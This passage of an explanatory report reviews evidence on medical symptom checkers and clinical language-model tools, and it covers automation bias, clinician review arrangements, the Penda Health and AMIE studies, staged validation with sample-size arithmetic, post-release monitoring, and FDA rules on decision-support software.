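Interviews suggest that chatbots affect people differently. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, several anxious users said that web searches had frightened them but a chatbot calmed them. Some people who usually put off seeing a doctor said that the chatbot prompted them to go. Both effects are welcome if the chatbot's advice was right, but interviews can't establish whether it was.

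### When symptom checkers led to better decisions

The most favourable evidence comes from Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker rather than a general language model. It asks its own questions and lists likely conditions with advice on care.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making*, compared it with ChatGPT in March 2024. They randomly assigned 600 people in Germany to see advice from one or the other about a written case based on a real patient. Before and after reading the advice, participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care.

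| Correct decisions | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |

ChatGPT made people more cautious, and they recognised fewer of the cases that needed no doctor, which means more needless visits. The gains on emergencies were not statistically significant for either tool. The researchers had typed in the full case themselves, so missing facts can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help. In separate interviews, one participant was sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first, which left the participant confused. Others who felt overwhelmed also decided to seek medical care quickly. The ChatGPT of early 2024 is long out of date, so the result is better evidence of how people respond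 to long lists of diagnoses than of how current models perform.

Evidence about real behaviour comes from Portugal, where Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, followed 1,470 adults who used Ada in a private hospital network's app. Three physicians judged which level of care each patient had needed. These figures cover about 380 patients who did not go to an emergency department:

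| | Right level of care |
|---|---|
| Plan before the assessment | 30% |
| Plan straight after the assessment | 35% |
| Care they actually received | 64% |

The assessment improved plans by only about 5 points. Most of the gain came later, after the app had offered links for booking suitable appointments. The largest change was from specialists to primary care, and offering a same-day primary care appointment can easily produce that shift. Cotte and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the links. Without a control group, they also can't show how much plans would have changed anyway. According to Ada Health, which makes Ada, the first author also advises the company.

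More patients made an emergency visit (21%) than had planned one before the assessment (13%), although the study's discussion mentions fewer emergency visits. The increase may be a benefit, since the physicians judged 72% of emergency visits appropriate, and patients who had not planned to go made more than half of the appropriate ones.

Only 5 of the 207 patients who chose less urgent care than planned later needed an emergency department, which is reassuring. However, most of the 207 had moved between less urgent options, such as from a specialist to a GP, and only 37 of the patients with known behaviour had given up a planned emergency visit. The physicians could not judge the 50 patients who stayed at home, and the researchers don't know what another 749 did. Either group could easily include patients whom the app had falsely reassured.

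Earlier symptom checkers shifted users' plans strongly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* cites 158,000 consultations with the symptom checker Buoy, after which 32% of users planned less urgent care than before and 4% planned more urgent care. Nobody checked whether the advice was right. Plans are also a poor guide to behaviour. In Portugal, only 45% of patients went on to receive the kind of care they had chosen straight after the assessment.

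### What to show, what to hold back and how to test it

Developers should make advice to seek emergency care appear immediately, before any number or explanation. Reassurance can usually wait for a clinician, because false reassurance is more dangerous than unnecessary emergency advice and a short delay does little harm. While the patient waits, the screen should show when the clinician will reply, which signs mean going to hospital now, and whom to call.

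The system should not show patients a numerical risk until the developer has checked it against real outcomes. It should never show them the model's confidence, which can be misleading. A long list of possible diagnoses is also better shown only to the clinician, unless the patient asks for it.

When the system shows a risk, an ordinary program should insert wording that the developer has already tested, so that a 3% risk always produces the same sentence. The sentence should give the outcome, the time period, the number in 100, and any important fact that the system lacks. The language model can then answer questions about it, but developers need to test those answers too, because a model that adds "so there's no need to worry" can undo careful wording.

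To test comprehension, a developer can randomly show different wordings to people like the intended users, including some who find reading or numbers difficult. Asking whether the message was clear is not enough. Better questions are:

- What would you do now, and by when?
- What would make you go to hospital sooner?
- Out of 100 people like you, how many will become seriously ill?
- What did the system not know about you?

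Readers should answer in their own words, and the developer should count dangerous misreadings separately from harmless ones. If 300 people read an emergency message and none of them thinks it is safe to wait, the true rate of that mistake is probably below 1%. A test with 30 people can't rule out a rate of 10%.

Some participants should type in their own symptoms, because a test that uses prewritten messages misses what they would have left out. The developer should contact every user about two weeks later to find out what they did, and make a special effort to reach those who stayed at home.

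## Review by clinicians, where to place it and what it misses

Developers who promise "a human in the loop" may mean that a clinician approves every answer before the patient sees it, or only that someone could read the conversation days later. The arrangement determines which errors the clinician can catch and whether they can catch them before the patient acts on them.

### Five arrangements

| What the clinician does | Errors the clinician can catch | How fast | Staff time |
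|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each answer before the patient sees it | False reassurance and false alarms | Before the patient acts, but the patient has to wait | Every case |
| Watches live, with power to stop the chat | Both, and questions the chatbot forgot to ask | Within moments | One clinician for the whole of every chat |
| Reviews afterwards | Both, but perhaps too late | Minutes to days | Every case or a sample |
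| Reviews only flagged cases | False alarms | As fast as the queue moves | The flagged cases |
| Receives the assessment as advice | Both, if the advice doesn't sway the clinician | During the visit | Little extra, because the clinician sees the patient anyway |

In theory, patients are best protected when a clinician approves each message before it is sent. Because this makes patients wait, it suits reassurance but not emergency advice. Clinicians already do similar work when they approve AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent.

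Editing removes errors that a reader can see. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. If a chatbot never asked a woman with a headache about jaw pain, the clinician reading the summary would see no mistake to correct.

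A clinician who watches the chat live can raise a missing question while the patient is still there to answer it, but this takes as long as the chat itself. Review afterwards takes less of the clinician's time and can still happen soon after the reply. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. That is soon enough for a rash, but a patient with a stroke may read a reassuring reply and put the phone away before the correction arrives.

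### The cases nobody flags

Clinicians who review only flagged cases can't catch false reassurance, because they don't see the patients the system wrongly rates as safe. If 2% of children become severely ill, the COVID-19 chatbot for children would flag about 561 of every 1,000 children, including 17 who become severely ill. Clinicians would read about 33 files for each of those 17. They would not review the other 439 files, which include the 3 severely ill children the chatbot missed.

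A random sample of the low-risk files would give the clinicians some chance of finding these children. If a share $q$ of low-risk files are misses, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ files is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Here $q$ is 3/439, so clinicians would read about 146 low-risk files for each miss they find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 440. The rarer the disease or the better the system, the more they have to read:

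| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 children | Low-risk files read per miss found | Files for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 3 | 146 | 440 |
| 2% | 95% | 1 | 437 | 1,310 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 0.75 | 591 | 1,770 |

Clinicians who read one in ten low-risk files will find, at best, one in ten of the children the system missed. Sampling can therefore measure how often the system fails, but it gives individual children little protection. It works only if the clinician can recognise a miss, which may be impossible from 15 yes-or-no answers. Follow-up calls to the families would show which children had become severely ill.

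It may be practical for clinicians to read every file, including those not flagged. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. If each file took as long to read, the 561 flagged files would take 42 hours and the other 439 would take 33. The extra 33 hours come to 11 for each missed child, which a clinic might willingly accept if its clinicians could tell from the files which children were in danger.

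Developers can also sample more heavily from files just below the threshold, where misses should be more common if the system ranks patients better than chance, and from files with missing facts. Selecting the cases in which the model is least confident is less promising, because Brodeur and colleagues found that their chatbot's confidence rose during a conversation but was not associated with whether its diagnoses were right.

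### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician who receives an assessment as advice to accept it when their own judgement should have corrected it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

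| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss in reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points. Use of the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

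Every physician in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training did not prevent automation bias, but it can't show whether the training reduced it. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether advice with this many errors is worse than no advice. A good model would be wrong in fewer than half of the cases, which would leave fewer errors to catch, but reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

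Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
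|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, so a hospital can't solve the problem just by assigning senior staff. However, the suggestions did not come from a language model, and they gave only a category, without a fluent explanation.

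Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the threshold. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they corrected a wrong answer 29 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. They changed right answers to wrong ones in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the true percentage under pressure.

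A hard case can mislead a physician and a model in the same way, so not every shared mistake is automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation but displayed possible diagnoses in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The display seems to account for this difference of about 17 percentage points, though the difference may be due to chance.

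### Advice that improves decisions

The same assistant improved diagnosis overall. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The comparison favors the assistant because physicians working without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

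*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in the same people. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

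Most of the harm happened when a source seemed to support the model's mistake.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician accepted the correction | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in its sources, so the citations may not have caused them to change their minds. Still, a link to a guideline offers no protection if the reader misjudges what the guideline supports.

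Physicians also rejected the model's correction in 61 of the 171 cases in which they were wrong and the model was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model alone was right about 88% of the time, somewhat better than the physicians did with its help.

Other trials have found this too. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that this did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. It also describes two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' work. In one, physicians using GPT-4 needed more time, and in the other, AI helped whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

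Adding a physician therefore doesn't guarantee a safer answer. However, everyone in these trials worked from the same written facts. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient and notice what the chat left out, so physicians probably contribute more there than these trials showed.

Advice from a language model seems to help physicians most in the areas they know least about. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that such advice improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased answers greatly reduced the improvement. A general practitioner may benefit more than a cardiologist from an estimate of heart risk, but is also less likely to notice when the estimate is wrong.

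Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring than the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had and had not received help from a chatbot, and could not tell the two groups apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this comparison can't show what they did on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong.

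### A checker in the background at Penda Health

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and a language model, GPT-4o, reviews them, rather than the reverse. As the clinician fills in the record, the tool, AI Consult, reads it and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can overrule it.

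In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which involved the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only the written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the gain may reflect better notes instead of better care.

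The clinicians did not heed the alerts at first. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert still active, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff, and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

A supervisor who read only the visits the tool rated red would have missed many diagnostic errors. Reviewers found such errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. These figures are rough because two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

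A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference may be due to chance.

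The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Experts did rate the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

At Penda, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. An expert panel judged 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians received no extra incentives to act on the alerts, unlike in the earlier study.

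### One hundred chats with a physician watching

In the Boston study of Google's chatbot AMIE, seven physicians shared supervision of the chats. The supervisor watched the patient's screen over a video call, with their own camera off. They had instructions to interrupt if they had an immediate concern that someone might come to harm, if the chat caused serious distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They could also correct AMIE's mistakes in the talk that followed each chat.

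Brodeur and colleagues report that none of these reasons arose. This is partly because the clinic had excluded most of the patients for whom they might have arisen. Besides emergencies, it excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with their mental health. Two more patients left the study during the chat, one because of pregnancy and one because of a mental health concern, as their appointment records did not show what they wanted to discuss. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test the chatbot with theories from the internet.

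Supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. One asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, but the primary paper describes only these three. With three such chats in 100, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, so reporting only that there were no safety stops understates what the supervisors contributed.

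The patient's own clinician was supposed to provide a further check at the appointment, using the transcript. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60, more than a quarter, they had not had a chance to read the transcript, even though this was a well-staffed study at a leading hospital. In 25 of the other 44, the clinician thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did.

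The study can show that patients will complete such a chat and that supervisors seldom need to intervene when patients are selected this carefully. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made care safer or what would have happened without supervision. Independent physicians rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses as similar in quality to the clinicians', but many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before making their own. Google's parent company paid for the study.

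### What makes review real

The clinician should record their own judgement before the system shows its assessment, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they agreed with the system or gave in to it. This does not always keep clinicians from giving in. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Questioning the model is no substitute, because Guo and colleagues found that models often abandon correct answers when someone suggests another.

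The reviewer's screen should show the facts behind the model's assessment. A reviewer who sees only "shortness of breath: yes" will probably agree with the model's score, but one who reads that a girl's lips have been blue since lunch will call the family. The screen should also list the questions the chatbot did not ask and those the patient could not answer, because omissions are hard to notice.

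Reviewers need enough time. A reviewer who clears 561 flagged files in an eight-hour day has 51 seconds for each. That pace may satisfy a legal duty of human oversight, but it leaves little chance of finding an error. When the queue grows too long, the system should never catch up by releasing reassuring messages that no reviewer has read.

The reviewer must be able to change the answer, contact the patient and arrange urgent care without asking the developer. Managers can unintentionally weaken this authority by comparing clinicians with their colleagues. At Penda, such comparisons led clinicians to act on more alerts, but the later panel judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician worried about their ranking may follow those alerts too.

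Finally, the clinic should record the model's assessment, the clinician's first judgement, the final decision, the reason for any override and what happened to the patient. The number of overrides means little by itself, because a reviewer who never overrules the model may be working with an excellent model or may be approving its assessments unread. The clinic can find out which by occasionally adding an invented case with a wrong assessment to the queue, with a marker hidden from the reviewer that keeps the case from reaching a real patient. If a reviewer approves "low risk" for an invented child with blue lips, the clinic can fix the review process before the same mistake harms a real child.

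## Validating before release and watching afterwards

A clinic can find many of a risk-assessment model's faults before patients rely on it, but this takes more than one kind of test. For example, testing the model on old records can show whether its risk estimates are accurate, but not what a frightened patient will type or do. Developers therefore need to test the model in stages and meet a condition before moving on to the next stage.

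| Stage | What the developer must show before moving on | What the stage can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the intended use | A clinician outside the team can tell which patients, outcome and action it covers | Whether the system works |
| Test on local past cases with known outcomes | It ranks patients at least as well as the score or clinicians it would assist | What patients would have typed |
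| Recalibrate and test on fresh cases | Stated risks match outcomes in patients who played no part in the correction | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Run silently | Accuracy holds on live cases, and staff could handle the alarms | How people respond to the answer |
| Run a supervised pilot | Users understand the answer, and supervisors catch the errors | Rare misses |
| Run a controlled trial | Patients do no worse than with usual care | Very rare harms |
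| Release with monitoring | Misses stay below a limit set in advance | Misses among people nobody follows up |

A developer can skip the controlled trial only where harm is implausible. It is plausible whenever patients see a risk before a clinician does.

### Writing down the intended use

The intended use is the stated purpose, users, patients and setting. "A health companion for everyone" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what the system has to get right. A hypothetical use that can be tested is a clinic network's chatbot for adults who write in about new chest pain. The chatbot asks questions in English, estimates the risk of a heart attack or another life-threatening cause within 30 days, and sends the result to a nurse, who calls the patient within the hour. About 2% of these adults have an emergency.

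The statement should also give the threshold, the action to take above it, the comparison (here, nurses working without the chatbot) and the highest miss rate the clinics will accept. The miss rate should be the share of emergencies that the system misses, rather than the share of its low-risk ratings that are wrong. Among 1,000 children at home, the COVID-19 chatbot would miss 3 of the 20 who become severely ill, or 15%. But those 3 are only 0.7% of the 439 children it rates as low risk, so a developer could advertise a miss rate below 1%. By that measure, even a program that rated all 1,000 children as low risk would have a miss rate of only 2%.

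### Past cases, including those the model has seen

The past cases should come from the place where the system will work and include every eligible patient from a given period. The developer runs the finished product on them, using the same model version, prompt and settings that it will use with patients. The system should see only what staff knew at the time, because later records can reveal the outcome, as when a discharge letter opens with "admitted after a heart attack". Outcomes can also be missing from the records. A patient whom the clinic sent home may have gone to another hospital that night, and would then be wrongly counted as healthy.

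Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, so that it reproduces a memorized answer instead of working it out. This can happen with exam questions, published case reports and the published vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. If a model trained since then scores better on those vignettes, that would be weak evidence of safer advice, because its training data may have included them. A clinic can avoid the problem, as Bigan and Dufour did, by testing on data newer than the model's training data, such as its own latest records, provided that its contract stops the vendor from training on them.

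Developers can cause a similar problem by testing many prompts and reporting the best score. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 emergencies, and each prompt would catch 90% of emergencies in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 95% by luck. Prompts tested on the same patients tend to make the same errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. The developer should choose the prompt on one set of cases, recalibrate the risks on local outcomes, and then test the result once on patients who came later. Later patients are a better test than a random half of the old ones because they also show whether the recalibration still works after a change of season or staff.

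### Running silently

In silent running, the system assesses live cases while nobody treating the patient sees its output. The developer learns how often facts are missing, how often the software fails, and how many alarms the nurses would receive. If the clinics have 150 chest-pain conversations a day and the system flags 20% of them, nurses would have 30 urgent calls to make each day, which may be more than they have time for.

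A chatbot can't be tested entirely silently, because patients have to see its questions. One option is to run only the risk assessment, on transcripts of ordinary nurse calls. Another is to let the chatbot ask its questions but withhold its risk estimate, so that a nurse advises every patient as usual. This also tests the questions, but the chatbot must still tell anyone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

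Silent running also raises an ethical problem. If the system flags a probable heart attack in a patient whom the nurse has told to rest, the researchers may see the result while there is still time to act. They should agree beforehand who checks such cases and when to contact the patient. The patient's safety matters more than a clean test, even though each contact lets the system's output affect care.

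### How many emergencies are enough

Suppose the system really misses a share $p$ of emergencies. The chance that it misses none of $n$ emergencies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result still leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 emergencies if the model misses none, and more with each miss. If 2% of conversations are emergencies, collecting 300 takes 15,000 conversations, or 100 days at these clinics.

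| Misses found | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1% | Conversations at 2% prevalence | Conversations at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 31,500 | 126,000 |

Even a good system will probably fail if the developer plans for exactly 300 emergencies. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of missing none of them. The developer should plan for more emergencies and set the number in advance, because adding patients until the result looks good also makes a dangerous system more likely to pass.

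The clinics can collect 300 emergencies faster by taking them from old records, but this finds only the emergencies that somebody recognised. To find the others, staff have to contact the patients the system reassured. If they can't reach 10% of users, about 30 of the 300 emergencies will be among those users, and 3 undetected misses among those 30 would be a miss rate of 1% across all 300.

The 300 must also be different patients, because repeated runs on one patient add little evidence, and they need to cover different diseases. If 6 of them have a tear in the aorta and the system catches all 6, it could still miss up to 39% of such patients.

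The same problem affects subgroups. If a tenth of the clinics' patients speak English as a second language, the 300 emergencies will include about 30 of them. With no misses among those 30, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%, which is too high to reassure those patients. Few organisations have enough patients to collect 300 emergencies from every group, so it is more practical to choose in advance a few groups for which failure is most likely or most harmful, recruit extra patients from them, and report each group's misses and calibration with the uncertainty. Testing many groups without a plan produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 40% even if no real difference exists.

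### From a supervised pilot to a trial

In a pilot, patients or clinicians see the model's answers for the first time, while a supervisor watches and can step in. It is the first real test of whether nurses read the result, patients understand it, and the supervisor can correct an error in time. However, a pilot is a poor test of rare misses. The Boston study of AMIE had no safety stops in 98 chats, which still leaves an upper limit of about 3% (3/98) on the rate of such stops.

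Even that figure is for stops rather than missed emergencies, and the clinic had ruled out emergencies beforehand. If 2% of the 98 conversations (about 2) had been emergencies, catching both would still leave an upper limit of 78% on the miss rate. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.

A controlled trial can show whether patients do better or worse with the system, because chance alone decides who gets it. If a harm affects a share $p_1$ of patients in usual care and the trial should detect a rate of $p_2$, each group needs about

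$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A trial needs about 3,800 patients per group to detect a rise in harm from 2% to 3%, and about 13,800 to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%. A trial that assigns clinicians instead of individual patients, as at Penda Health, needs more, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Few developers can afford a trial this large, but a clinic network that intends to release the system anyway can introduce it at its clinics in random order and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting for it.

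### Monitoring and stopping rules

After release, the clinics should keep contacting a sample of the patients the system reassured, and a named clinician should have the authority to switch the system off without asking the developer. The clinics also need enough nurses to take over when that happens, because otherwise the clinician will probably be reluctant to switch it off.

A stopping rule works best if the clinics set it before problems appear. If the system misses 1% of emergencies, the clinics should expect 3 misses in 300. A rule to pause the system at 7 misses would wrongly stop it about 3% of the time, and would stop a system that misses 3% of emergencies about 79% of the time. But 300 emergencies take 100 days to collect, so the clinics also need faster warnings. If the system normally rates 60% of conversations as low risk, a rise to 75% in a day of 150 conversations is very unlikely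 to be chance. That shift doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, but it is a good reason to pause the system and investigate. Even a single serious miss, such as telling a patient who is having a heart attack with typical symptoms to stay at home, should lead to an investigation the same day.

Effective treatment can also make a well-calibrated system look wrong. Suppose the system correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of dying without early treatment, and early treatment then prevents half of the deaths. Only 15 patients die, so the stated risk looks twice as high as it should be. If a developer recalibrates the system on these patients, it will give similar patients a risk of 15%, which may be too low to trigger the treatment that saved the others. Where possible, the clinics should check the system against diagnoses that treatment on arrival can't undo, such as a heart attack confirmed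 by blood tests. They should also record which patients staff treated because of an alert.

### New models and edited prompts

A vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the interface, and even a small edit to the prompt can change the advice. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to think like a frontline clinician, the results differed greatly between models. Any change therefore needs new tests, in proportion to what it could affect.

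| Change | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | A fixed set of emergencies and cases near the threshold, with several runs of each |
| New model version | The same, then calibration on fresh cases and a silent run |
| New language, age group or clinic | Past cases from that group, a silent run and a supervised pilot |
| New condition or outcome | Everything, starting with the intended use |

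Saved conversations are useful for these tests, but they contain the old model's questions. They can show whether the new model would assess the same facts safely, but not whether it would have asked for them. To test which questions the new model asks, the developer needs simulated patients who can answer them.

The clinics should use a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and the contract should require notice before the vendor withdraws it. Thirty days' notice is too short if collecting 300 emergencies takes 100 days. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked in an August 2026 discussion paper how manufacturers could detect and respond to vendors' updates, for instance through contracts and technical controls. The agency also made clear that manufacturers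 must evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. The clinics therefore need their own test results, even if the vendor's are good.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Published checklists set out what researchers should report about such tests. Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI in 2024 for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Its 27 items cover the patients, the outcome, the reason for the sample size, the handling of missing data, calibration as well as discrimination, and performance in different groups. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, adapts the list to language models and includes details such as the exact model version and the prompts. Researchers need the exact version to be sure of repeating a study on the same model, and Ay and colleagues did not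 have it.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians use a decision-support system with live patients. It covers who the users were, what training they had, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred. It suits the supervised pilot, where AUCs alone would omit most of the important information.

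None of these guidelines sets a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow every item and still report that a system misses half of all emergencies. Researchers usually fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody inspects the product. "TRIPOD-compliant" in a sales brochure therefore describes how a study was reported, not whether the system is safe. The checklists are most useful to buyers as questions to ask vendors. If a vendor can't supply the prompt, the model version and the number of emergencies in the test, the buyer can't tell whether the results apply to the product.

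### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, lists the four conditions in the statute, all of which the software must meet:

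- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot can fail the first condition when a patient uploads a photo of a rash, since the FDA counts any image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose. A stream of readings from a glucose sensor also fails this condition, though a typed blood pressure reading is acceptable. Software that advises patients or their families fails the third condition and meets the definition of a device. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products for patients.

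Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave clinicians a risk probability for a specific disease was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA has deleted that statement but has not accepted that risk scores meet the third condition. It uses "enforcement discretion" for some of them: the software is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to apply its requirements. The examples below come from the guidance and from a presentation by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

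| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider | Enforcement discretion |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan care | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulated device |
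| Detects stroke or sepsis in a patient's records and alerts a clinician | Regulated device |

Urgency matters because a clinician who has minutes to act can't check the reasons for a prediction, and Faruq and Deoras warn that automation bias increases then. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not specify how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to escape review. The examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and the chest-pain chatbot's 30-day risk prediction falls within it. That chatbot would probably be a regulated device anyway, because its purpose is to find emergencies.

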